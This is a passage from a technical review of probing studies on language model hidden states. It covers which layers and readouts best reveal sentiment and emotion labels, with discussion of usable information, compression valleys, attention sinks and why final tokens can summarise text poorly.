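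The pattern across layers is different for the final token. In the 3B and 8B models, its best layer for film reviews is always between 11 and 14, and the best pooled layer is never later. The claim that sentiment is a mid-layer feature is therefore mainly a finding about the final token, which contains information about earlier words only after attention brings it in. The 1B model fits this pattern less well, because its pooled readouts also did best at layers 8 and 10 of 16.

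*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found the same difference in layer depth for another label, whether a question is rhetorical. Mean pooling gave usable signals in earlier layers than the final token did, but in deeper layers the final token generally did better. Pooling therefore makes some labels readable in earlier layers without necessarily making them easier to read overall.

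### Why is emotion easiest to read at the first layer?

On the Emotion tweets, the best pooled readout was at layer 1 in the 1B and 3B models and at layer 0 in the 8B model. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that emotions are easier to find in early layers than sentiment is. This is puzzling if recognising an emotion takes more understanding than telling praise from criticism.

The probes may mostly detect emotion words. The 8B model's layer 0 comes after only one round of attention, so a pooled vector there is still close to a bag of words. If the words in a tweet nearly determine its label, later layers can add little useful information, and the other information they add may make the words harder to recover.

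The strong performance of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, fits this explanation. At layer 0 of the 8B model, it scored 86.55% on max-pooled vectors, within six tweets of the best result. A decision tree splits texts by whether a number exceeds a threshold. On a max-pooled vector, the number exceeds the threshold if any token in the text has a high enough value in that dimension. Layer 0 is so close to the embeddings that this test amounts to checking whether the text contains one of a certain group of words.

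From the 1B to the 8B model, the best pooled score on Emotion rose from 78.80% to 86.85%, while the final-token score stayed between 68% and 70%. One possible reason is that the hidden states grow from 2,048 to 4,096 numbers, which gives a linear probe more freedom to give each word its own score. Larger models might also learn better embeddings, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Saravia, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *CARER*, used 339 hashtags to collect English tweets and labeled each tweet by the hashtag at its end, without having annotators judge what the rest of the tweet expressed. For example, a tweet ending in #depressed or #grief counted as sadness, and one ending in #mad counted as anger.

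KDnuggets' *Using Hugging Face Transformers for Emotion Detection in Text* shows the first training example from a six-emotion version of the dataset, with the same labels that Di Palma and colleagues used. The text, "i didnt feel humiliated", is labeled sadness. A classifier that associates "humiliated" with sadness would match this label, but a reader who notices "didnt" might well not. One example can't show how common such labels are, but where they occur, a probe that handles negation better would score lower.

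Published word-count scores offer only indirect evidence. Saravia and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts and got an average F1 score of 0.57. F1 combines the share of an emotion's tweets that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Adding counts of two- and three-word phrases, and giving rarer ones more weight, raised the score to 0.63. These scores look far too low for word counts to explain 86.85% accuracy, but they come from a different version of the data, with about 664,000 tweets and eight emotions, which include trust, disgust and anticipation but not love.

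The eight-emotion version was harder for other methods too. DeepMoji, a neural network trained on over a billion tweets with emojis, scored 0.59 on it, and Saravia and colleagues' own method scored 0.79. On the smaller, six-emotion version, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 92.7%, according to its model card on Hugging Face. The low word-count scores on eight emotions therefore don't show that word counts would do badly on six.

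*Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* offers a closer comparison with Aug-Linear, a classifier that uses a language model to give each short phrase a fixed score, then adds up the scores. Aug-Linear was considerably more accurate than simpler interpretable methods on three datasets, including SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, but only slightly more accurate on Emotion. This matches the Llama results, as a language model's knowledge of phrases helps more with film reviews, whose sentiment is best read after several layers, than with the tweets, whose labels are best read almost immediately.

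An easy, direct test would be to train a word-count classifier on the same 6,000 tweets, test it on the same 2,000, and compare it with the probes at the embeddings and at layer 0. Di Palma and colleagues applied all twelve classifiers to hidden states and did not include this baseline. Without it, the early peak is better evidence about this dataset than about where language models represent emotion in general. Even within the dataset, the peak isn't firm, because layer 10 of the 1B model tied with layer 1 at 78.80%.

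### Emotion in Reddit comments

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, found a much later peak. They assembled about 400,000 short Reddit-style texts, sorted into anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They trained a small neural-network probe on the final token at five depths in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The test set had equal numbers of each class, so chance accuracy was about 14.3%.

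| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (embeddings) | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% (last layer) | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The chance score at the embeddings is compatible with the Llama results on tweets. The last-layer scores nearly match those Zhang and Zhong report for texts wrapped in the model's chat template, a set of fixed markers around the user's message, so they apparently used that format. Every input would then end in the same token, so only a pooled probe could have done better than chance at the embeddings.

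Both curves peak before the last layer, then fall slightly by the last layer, by 1.1 points in Qwen and 0.8 in Llama. The drop is probably real, because the balanced test set must have contained roughly 21,000 texts, which puts the standard error of a difference between two layers at about 0.4 points. Only five depths were tested, so the true peak could lie anywhere in the upper half of the model. Zhang and Zhong suggest that emotion is slightly less distinct in the last layer because that layer prepares to predict the next token.

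Both studies probed Llama-3.2-3B, which helps separate the effect of the readout from that of the data. Di Palma and colleagues got their best final-token emotion score at layer 4 of 28, while Zhang and Zhong's accuracy rose by another 4 points between layers 7 and 14. Pooling can't explain the difference, because both studies read a single token. The texts, labels, probe and chat template all differed, and any of them could have moved the peak.

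The language model Qwen3-32B assigned the Reddit labels. It also rewrote neutral comments to express a chosen emotion and composed new ones from examples. Among the texts with an emotion label, rewritten and composed ones slightly outnumber natural comments, and fewer than a quarter of the fear texts are natural. Probes may therefore score well partly because a language model's hidden states make it easy to recognize how another language model writes when asked to express fear. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge a risk of circularity, since Qwen models both supplied the labels and were the models under study.

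Their comparison of model versions also shows how much the form of the input can matter. In all three Llama sizes, probes on the last layer of the instruction-tuned model did worse on plain text than probes on the original pretrained model. At 3B, the tuned model scored 71.5% and the pretrained model 75.5%. Adding the chat template raised the tuned model's score to 76.7%. In the Qwen models, tuning helped a little even on plain text. Di Palma and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either the tuned or untuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tuned version scored 1.4 points higher on SST-2 and 1.4 points lower on Emotion.

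### Sentiment and topic in diffusion models

Diffusion language models show a slower rise for sentiment. *Steering Without Breaking* trained logistic regressions on mean-pooled hidden states to classify 2,000 IMDB reviews as positive or negative. It ran each review through the model three times, masking a different half of the tokens each time. Its topic probes sorted news articles into four subjects.

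| Model | Layers | Sentiment at layer 0 | Best sentiment | Sentiment at last layer | Best topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (124M) | 12 | 80.9% | 84.7% (layer 8) | 84.4% | 79.1% (layer 11) |
| SEDD (124M) | 12 | 81.5% | 83.2% (layer 11) | 83.2% | – |
| Dream (7B) | 28 | 88.5% | 98.2% (layer 17) | 98.0% | 95.3% (layer 23) |
| LLaDA (8B) | 32 | 86.4% | 98.1% (layer 23) | 97.9% | 95.7% (layer 28) |

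LLaDA's layers are numbered 0 to 31, so layer 0 is presumably again the output of the first layer. Probes at layer 0 already achieve at least three quarters of their eventual margin over chance. The visible words account for much of the sentiment signal in these models too.

These probes kept improving well into the model, unlike the pooled probes on Llama. In LLaDA, accuracy was 88.1% at layer 4, 95.5% at layer 14 and 97.3% at layer 20, and then levelled off at about 98%. LLaDA has a Llama-type architecture and the same number of layers as Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama's IMDB accuracy was at its best at layer 4. Masking might cause the delay, because the model has to infer sentiment from the remaining words. However, the two models were also trained differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

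The rise isn't always steady. SEDD's accuracy fell from 81.5% at layer 0 to 77.8% at layer 4 and didn't pass its starting level until layer 8. MDLM has the same architecture and training data but a different training objective, and its accuracy rose from the start. This suggests that the objective caused the dip.

The accuracies near 98% are surprisingly high for reviews with half their tokens missing, and the test procedure may have inflated them. The probes were tested with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set. The three masked copies of a review count as separate data points, and nothing in the description indicates that they were kept in the same fold. If they were split across folds, a probe could have matched a test review to a copy in its training data instead of detecting sentiment. That would more clearly raise the curves than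 change their order, but it could also favour layers where individual reviews are easy to identify.

Topic peaked later than sentiment in all three models with a published topic peak, by three to six layers. The explanation in *Steering Without Breaking* is that topic is a more global property, spread over many tokens, and needs deeper processing. The evidence for this is thin. Sentiment accuracy in Dream varied by only 0.6 points between layers 13 and 27, so its peak at layer 17 could easily have come a few layers later. The two labels also came from different texts, and a comparison between film reviews and news articles can't show whether the difference lies in the label or in the genre. (The best layer for a probe isn't always the best for changing a model's output, either: in MDLM, steering sentiment worked best at layers 5 to 7, before the probing peak.)

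### A shorter model for sentiment

If an early layer works as well as any other for classification, the layers above it are unnecessary. Di Palma and colleagues used this idea to build a model called SentriLlama. It keeps a Llama model's embeddings and its layers up to the one that works best for a given dataset, discards the layers above, and attaches the best-performing probe.

| Dataset | SentriLlama 8B | Fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 Large |
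|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.05% | 95.99% |
| IMDB | 95.79% | 95.34% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 92.03% | 86.71% |
| Emotion | 86.85% | 87.65% |

Only the lead on Rotten Tomatoes is clearly larger than sampling error. The comparison on SST-2 comes down to a single review.

The savings over the full model are large. On SST-2, peak memory fell from 15.4 to 3.2 gigabytes and the time per text from 37.7 to 5.3 milliseconds. DeBERTa needed only 0.8 gigabytes but took 22 milliseconds. Di Palma and colleagues do not regard the result as a small model that could replace DeBERTa, because it still needs every layer below the chosen one.

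Their parameter counts probably understate the savings. They list the 8B version for SST-2 at 3.5 billion parameters but report its accuracy from layer 3. The embeddings have about 525 million parameters and each layer about 218 million, so a model cut after layer 3 has about 1.4 billion, while 3.5 billion corresponds to keeping roughly 14 layers. The memory figure also fits the smaller model, because 3.5 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 7 gigabytes alone. Most likely, the list of sizes assumes a middle layer, while the accuracy and memory figures come from layer 3. Layers 3 and 14 differ by only one correctly classified review, so cutting at layer 3 removes eleven more layers with almost no effect on accuracy.

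### How large is the advantage over prompting?

Di Palma and colleagues also prompted the full models in three ways: with instructions alone, with a few worked examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. For the 8B model, the best prompt on each film-review dataset came within 1.2 to 2.6 points of the best probe. On Emotion, the best prompt scored 56.05% and the probe 86.85%.

The prompts were not strong baselines. The step-by-step version told the model to reason privately and print only a number, so it could not write out its reasoning. With the 1B model, this prompt scored 49.9% on SST-2 and exactly 50% on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, as if the model had given the same answer every time. The templates also put the instructions for choosing a number in the assistant's turn, where the model's reply normally goes, which may have confused small models. The prompts with worked examples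 included only two for sentiment and six for emotion, while each probe was trained on thousands of labelled texts.

Meyoyan and Del Corro likewise found that trained readouts on a frozen Llama-3.2-3B substantially outperformed prompting on sentiment and emotion. Their readouts also learned from labelled data, so we can't use this result to separate what the model's hidden states contain from what the readouts learned from the labels.

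The labels matter most on the Emotion dataset. A probe trained on thousands of tweets can learn which hashtag people tend to attach to which words. A prompted model gets only the names of the six emotions, and nothing in the prompt indicates that "i didnt feel humiliated" should count as sadness. Its low score may reflect reasonable answers that differ from the labels as much as a failure to recognise emotion.

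Zhang and Zhong's results support this reading. They prompted their models with the same instructions that Qwen3-32B had followed when it assigned the labels, so the prompt and the labels shared one definition of each emotion. The probe still beat prompting by 20.7 points in Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 1.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama figure understates the probe's lead because it leaves out the 6.4% of replies that did not follow the required format. Counting those as errors would put the probe about 5 points ahead, still far less than the 31-point gap that Di Palma and colleagues found with the same model on the hashtag labels.

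## Why can the last layer be harder to read than a middle one?

When probe accuracy falls near the last layer, that layer may still contain everything a middle layer contains, but in a form that a linear probe can't use as well. Training probably causes much of this change in form, because the last layer only has to predict the next token. Another popular explanation, that middle layers are easy to read because they compress the text, has weaker support.

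### What a later layer can contain

Information theory measures the uncertainty about a label Y by its entropy, H(Y), which is 1 bit if positive and negative reviews are equally common. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount of that uncertainty that disappears once X is known:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The data processing inequality limits what computation can do to this quantity. For any function t,

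I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Each layer of a frozen model computes its hidden states only from those of the layer before it. The full set after layer 20 therefore can't contain more information about the input, such as a review's sentiment, than the full set after layer 10.

This limit applies to whole layers, not to single tokens. The final token's state after layer 20 depends on every token's state after layer 19, so it can contain more information than the final token's state did after layer 19. An average of the token states can also gain information from one layer to the next. At layer 0 the average does not reflect word order, but in later layers it can, because attention has made each token's state depend on the words before it.

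### Do different texts ever get the same hidden state?

The inequality allows later layers to lose information but doesn't require it. A layer loses information about the text only if two different texts end up with the same hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens, even to the final token alone. Write r(s; θ) for the final token's last-layer state, given a prompt s and model weights θ. If the initial weights are random and training takes a finite number of gradient steps of ordinary size, then with probability one

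s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof starts with two fixed prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the weights. The operations in a transformer are real-analytic (a convergent power series describes them near every point), so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero for all weights, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts, for example by making an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. A gradient step can't map a region of weights that has volume into a set that has none, so training doesn't make the states coincide either. There are finitely many prompts up to a maximum length, so the result covers all of them at once.

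Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the final-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested.

A state that identifies the text exactly has the same mutual information with a sentiment label as the text does. The argument should also hold for a model cut off at an earlier layer, provided that attention has taken place. If it does, mutual information is the same from the first layer onwards, so changes in it cannot explain why probe accuracy rises through the layers and falls near the end.

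Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for mutual information, but two states can be different and still be hard to tell apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts had hidden states only 0.001 apart after the first layer. A linear probe's total, w·h + b, can differ between those prompts by at most 0.001 times the length of w. To give one prompt p = 0.88 and the other p = 0.12, the totals must differ by 4, so w would need a length of at least 4,000. The closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart, but that doesn't show that the last layer is easier to read, because hidden states tend to get longer with depth.

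The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to recover a text from one vector either. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly with an algorithm called SIPIT, including all 20 tokens of each of 100 prompts to GPT-2 Small, but SIPIT requires the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer. It works from left to right and tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed state, so only one token is unknown at each step.

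Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried the harder task of rebuilding the text from the final token's last-layer state alone. Badger trained a separate decoder network for each frozen model. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder got 34.8% of the tokens right in 16-token texts, 11.2% in 64-token texts and 5.3% in 512-token texts.

In Badger's smaller models, the training objective strongly affected how much of the input the decoder could recover. On 512-token texts, it recovered 4.7% of tokens from a transformer with random weights, 5.0% from one trained to predict the next token, and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input. Badger argues that predicting a token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so next-token training does little to make a model keep the rest in a recoverable form.

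### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a measure that fits probing better than mutual information. They start with a set V of permitted classifiers, such as all logistic regressions. Each classifier f takes an input x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each label y. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

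I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without any input. V must include classifiers that ignore x, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only logistic regressions, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss a linear probe could reach.

A probe's loss on held-out texts therefore estimates H_V(Y | X), as *Conditional probing* (2021) points out. It is only an estimate because training on limited data may not find the best classifier in V.

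Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages as an example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the original text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for an ordinary text classifier. Decryption adds no information about the topic but makes it easy to predict. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says it isn't one, because the computation only makes existing information more usable. Both agree that the inequality holds for mutual information and can fail for usable information.

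The early layers of a language model make sentiment or grammar readable, much as decryption does for a coded message. Later layers can do the reverse, reducing the usable information without removing any information.

### An example with two numbers

Let s be a text's sentiment and t another of its properties. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. Suppose the model's hidden state is (s, t) at layer A and (s·t, t) at layer B.

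| s | t | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

At layer A, a linear probe with w = (10, 0) and b = 0 always assigns the correct answer a probability above 0.9999. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information about s is 1 bit.

At layer B, the positive texts are at opposite corners of a square and the negative texts are at the other two. Let the probe have weights (a, c) and bias b. Define the margin of a text as the probe's total if s = +1, and minus the total if s = −1, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. In the order of the table, the margins are:

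a + c + b, −a − c + b, a − c − b, −a + c − b

They always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. A straight line can therefore classify at most three of the four cases correctly, or 75%.

Logistic regression doesn't reach 75% accuracy. Its loss is a convex function of the margin, so the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. The average margin is zero, where the loss is 1 bit. The probe reaches this minimum by setting all its weights to zero and predicting p = 0.5 every time, so the usable information at layer B is zero for logistic regression. A line with a = c = 1 and b = −1 gets three cases right, but its loss on the fourth is so large that the average is 1.44 bits, and training moves away from it.

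However, the mutual information with the sentiment is 1 bit at both layers. Multiplying the two coordinates gives s·t·t = s, so a probe that can multiply can recover the sentiment perfectly.

The method in *Conditional probing* can detect this kind of difference. It trains one probe on a baseline vector padded with zeros and another on the baseline plus a second vector, then compares their losses. With layer B as the baseline, adding layer A lowers the loss from 1 bit to nearly zero. The same comparison in a real model would show whether a linear probe can get information from a middle layer that it can't get from the last one.

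Real models probably don't scramble sentiment as thoroughly as layer B does. If they did, non-linear classifiers would do far better than linear ones, but in Di Palma and colleagues' experiments on the final token, they did little better. The change is more likely to be milder: other features grow or come to share the same directions as sentiment, which makes the probe's signal noisier.

### How next-token prediction changes the last layers

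Later tokens can use a token's middle-layer hidden state through attention, and the model also builds that token's own next-token prediction from it. No attention follows the last layer, so the hidden state there is used only for the prediction. Training therefore doesn't push the last layer to preserve features that don't affect the next token. For example, the sentences after "great film ." and "awful film ." could begin with many of the same words.

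In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) measured this change in a 12-layer transformer with 92 million parameters, excluding its vocabulary tables. Kim trained the model on 20 billion tokens of web text. At each layer, one linear probe predicted the token before the current one and another predicted the token after it.

Kim reports that the probe's loss in predicting the previous token rose from 2.16 nats (natural-log units) at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. This is equivalent to the probability given to the correct token falling from 11.5% to 1.9%. Guessing the previous token from the current token alone gives a loss of about 5.24 nats, so the probe lost about three fifths of its advantage over this baseline in two layers.

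Kim also trained models that split the two jobs between separate stacks of layers, called towers. The state tower processes the context, and the prediction tower reads from it and produces the next-token scores. In the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads the state tower's last layer.

| Where the probe reads | Previous-token loss (nats) | Next-token loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, layer 12 | 3.98 | 3.69 |
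| Sequential, state tower, layer 12 | 2.03 | about 5 |
| Sequential, prediction tower, layer 12 | 4.45 | 3.51 |
| Guess from the current token alone | 5.24 | 5.24 |

The top of the state tower is as deep as the top of the ordinary transformer, yet the previous token is still easy to read there, so depth alone can't explain why it is harder to read at the top of the transformer. In the prediction tower, the previous token became harder to read over the later layers as the next token became easier, as expected if prediction drives the change. This version of Sequential has twice as many parameters as the transformer, but a version with six layers in each tower and the same number of parameters as the transformer gave a similar previous-token loss of 1.95 at the top of its state tower.

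These results concern the identity of one token in a small model, not sentiment. Sentiment could well be better preserved, because it affects many of the words that follow in a review, while the exact previous token often matters less once the model has formed a prediction. That would fit the small late drop that Zhang and Zhong found for emotion.

Kim's probes also underestimate what the last layer contains. The next-token probe had a loss of 3.69, compared with about 2.87 for the model itself, though Kim measured the two on somewhat different tokens. The model computes its output by applying a linear map to the rescaled last-layer state, so a linear classifier can do much better than the probe did. Most of the gap probably comes from the probe's more limited training.

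### The compression valley

Skean and colleagues explain the strength of middle layers differently. They argue that these layers strike a balance between keeping information and discarding noise, and they measure compression by matrix-based entropy. For one text, let X be the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of its tokens at some layer, and let σ₁, σ₂, … be its singular values, which measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then

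p_j = σ_j² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

H(X) = −Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy is high if the tokens' vectors spread evenly over many directions and close to zero if one direction dominates. Skean and colleagues found that entropy in Pythia drops in the middle layers and rises again towards the last layer. This dip, the compression valley, was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training.

Matrix-based entropy doesn't measure how much a hidden state reveals about the text. Suppose a text has two tokens with perpendicular vectors of equal length. Then p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, and the entropy is 1 bit. If one vector becomes 100 times as long, the entropy falls to about 0.0015 bits, although the other vector hasn't changed and a probe could read it as well as before.

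Something close to this happens in real models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) traced the valley to massive activations, which are extremely large values in the hidden states of a few tokens, usually the marker that opens the input. In the six models they plotted, this token's vector became 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the early layers, and the entropy fell below 0.5 bits at the same point.

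They also proved that one very long vector forces the entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the opening marker's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. The largest squared singular value is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all directions v of length 1. Choosing v to point along the marker's vector gives

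σ₁² ≥ M + αR

and therefore, with c = M/R,

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

If a text has 100 tokens and the marker's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, c is about 10,000, so at least 99.99% of the total lies along one direction even if α is zero. The entropy then can't exceed about 0.002 bits, out of a possible 6.6, whatever the other 99 vectors contain.

An ablation supports the theory. In Llama 3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first layer's feed-forward step adds to the opening marker. The marker's vector then stayed at most about twice as long as the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the massive activations build up in several stages, removing one stage undid only part of the compression.

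### Attention sinks

The same ablation removed the model's attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning. Attention weights must sum to one, so even when no earlier token is useful to an attention head, the head must still put its weight somewhere. The opening marker is a convenient place because the vector that attention copies from it is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the current token.

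Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information between tokens, sinks then largely stop the mixing in the middle layers, and late layers refine each token for prediction. If so, the valley could matter for probes because the middle layers come after the model has gathered the context but before it has reshaped each state to predict the next token.

However, sinks and massive activations don't always occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that changing the normalization, the step that rescales hidden states inside a layer, can suppress massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also saw sinks persist in some models after an ablation removed the compression.

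Other work supports a link between sinks and low entropy without relying on vector length. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter Qwen model that multiplies the attention output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. This gating spread the output over more directions and weakened the direction associated with the sink. They standardized every dimension first, so a uniform change of scale can't explain the result. However, they measured the attention output, not the full residual stream that probes usually read.

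### Does compression make the middle easier to read?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes on SST-2 and several question-answering datasets and repeated Skean and colleagues' 32 embedding tasks on larger models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the models' depth, inside the compressed phase, while next-token prediction kept improving to the end. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection, because they define the compressed phase as roughly 20% to 85% of depth, and a peak almost anywhere outside the first and last few layers would fall inside it. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is also very long in nearly all layers, so its length doesn't distinguish the middle ones.

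The mechanism also has a gap, because a probe on the final token never reads the opening marker's vector, and neither does a pooled probe that leaves the marker out. The marker can affect these probes only through attention. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the ablation and measuring whether probes on the other tokens get worse in the middle layers. If they didn't, the low entropy would be a side effect with little relevance to probing.

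Comparisons between models are evidence against compression as a general explanation. BERT's entropy stays high at all depths and Mamba's is fairly flat, but in both models some intermediate layer outperformed the last one on the embedding tasks. A middle layer can therefore do better than the last without a large drop in entropy in the middle layers.

Compression isn't sufficient for good task scores either. Rizwan and colleagues found that scores dipped in middle layers where entropy was at its lowest or just starting to recover. By the compression account, these layers should have scored best. The team saw a similar dip in KaLM, a bidirectional embedding model built from Gemma 3, although its entropy stayed roughly constant.

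Vision models offer some evidence for the training objective instead. Skean and colleagues trained probes to recognize the contents of images at each layer of five vision transformers:

| Model | What it learned to do | Where probes did best |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Name the object in an image | Last layer |
| BEiT | Fill in hidden patches | Last layer |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | Last layer |
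| DINOv2 | Give matching vectors to altered versions of an image | Last layer |
| AIM | Predict the next patch in a sequence | Intermediate layers |

AIM was the only one of the five models trained by a method like next-token prediction, and the only one with both an entropy valley and an intermediate peak. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than whether the data are words or images. But AIM is a single model, and the five differ in more than their objectives. BERT also doesn't fit a simple division between next-token models and the rest. It learned by filling in hidden words, yet its last layer wasn't the best on average.

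The idea fits BERT better when stated more broadly. The last layers specialize in whatever output the model is trained to produce, and a label is easiest to read there if it resembles that output. ViT's output is the same label that the probe predicts. BERT learned which words fit a context, and its last layer was the best place to detect a randomly replaced word. Sentiment resembles neither the next token nor a hidden word, so it can be easier to read from an earlier layer in both next-token models and BERT.

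### Dimensions on very different scales

Sometimes a layer looks uninformative only because its largest dimensions distort the measurement. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five "rogue dimensions" of the 768 in each hidden state dominated the usual similarity scores in the later layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

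These scores are often cosine similarities, which measure the angle between two vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel removed one of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer 11 and recomputed the cosine similarity of pairs of tokens. The new values explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Rogue dimensions like this one, which dominate the scores, mattered much less to the models' own predictions.

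The remedy is to standardize each dimension j, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

z_j = (h_j − mean_j) / sd_j

Earlier work had found that the late layers of these models matched human judgements of word similarity very poorly. After standardization, representation quality no longer declined in the late layers, so much of the apparent decline had come from how quality was measured.

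Suppose, for example, a hidden state has two dimensions. The first has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 10, and its variation is unrelated to sentiment. The second is +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. Two texts typically differ by about 14 in the first dimension and by at most 2 in the second, so a text's nearest neighbour often has the opposite sentiment. After standardization, the typical difference in the first dimension shrinks to 1.4, while texts with opposite sentiments still differ by 2 in the second.

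An ideal linear probe wouldn't need this correction, because it could ignore the first dimension from the start. Any weights it could use after standardization have an exact equivalent before it, so standardization doesn't change the information a linear probe can use.

Real probes are less flexible, because most have a penalty on large weights or a limited number of training steps. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs a weight 100 times as large as the same feature with a standard deviation of 1, which makes a penalty on squared weights 10,000 times as large. Since the scale of hidden states changes with depth, the same penalty can restrict a probe much more at one layer than at another. Kim's previous-token probes used standardized dimensions, so differences in scale are unlikely to explain the probes' loss of accuracy.

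Massive activations cause a related problem for mean pooling, but mostly in the middle layers. If the opening marker's vector has a length of 1,000 and is included in the average, it contributes 50 to the mean of a 20-token text and 40 to that of a 25-token text. Five extra tokens then move the pooled vector by 10 units, which can easily exceed the effect of a change in sentiment. Standardization only partly helps, because the size of the marker's contribution really does differ between texts. Leaving the marker out of the average removes the problem. By the last layer, the marker's vector is much closer in length to the others, so this distortion would tend to hide an advantage of the middle layers rather than create one.

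## Why can the final token be a poor summary of the text?

The final token is the only one whose hidden state can depend on the whole text. However, a feature reaches that state only if attention copies it from the words that express it, and next-token training encourages this copying only when the feature helps predict what follows. A probe on the final token can therefore do much worse than a probe on all the tokens. Di Palma and colleagues found an 18-point gap between the two on emotional tweets with Llama-3.1-8B. The final token works much better when the input ends with a question about the text, or when the model was trained to use that token's hidden state as its output.

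### Access is not storage

The final token's state may not summarize the text, even though the token has access to all of it. That access is the usual reason for treating the state as a summary, as in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026).

In the earlier example, "great film .", the full stop's state can show that the text is positive only if an attention head at the full stop gives "great" substantial weight. The head also has to copy the sentiment of "great", since it may copy only some of a token's features. The sentiment then has to be distinguishable from the rest of the full stop's state, which includes the full stop's own embedding and the information the model is building up to predict the next token.

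The attention weight on a sentiment word affects how accurately a probe can read sentiment from the final token. Suppose a head gives "great" or "awful" a weight a, which moves the full stop's state by 2a or −2a along the sentiment direction. Suppose other features add unrelated, normally distributed noise along the same direction, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that checks the sign is then right with probability Φ(2a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

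| Attention weight on the sentiment word | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 57.9% |
| 1/30 (even attention over 30 tokens) | 52.7% |

Without the unrelated variation, any weight above zero would be enough, because the probe could compensate with larger weights of its own. The example is also pessimistic, since a real model has many heads and layers, and most reviews contain more than one word of praise or blame.

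A language model also has little need for a complete summary at any one token. If a later token needs the sentiment of "great", it can attend to "great" directly. Kim's two-tower models provide some evidence that recent states don't carry everything forward. When Kim let the prediction tower read only the state tower's 64 most recent states, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.40 nats per token, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct token by 27–33%. All 64 states had access to the earlier text, but they evidently didn't contain everything that the prediction tower needed in a form it could use. (A tower trained under this restriction might have learned to get more from them.)

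### How much can one word change the final state?

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on how much a small change to one input token can change the final token's state in the last layer. The bound sums over every path from token i to the final token n, where each layer either moves information to a later token or keeps it at the same one. Each path's contribution is proportional to the product of the attention weights along it, with an allowance for the residual stream carrying information forward at the same token.

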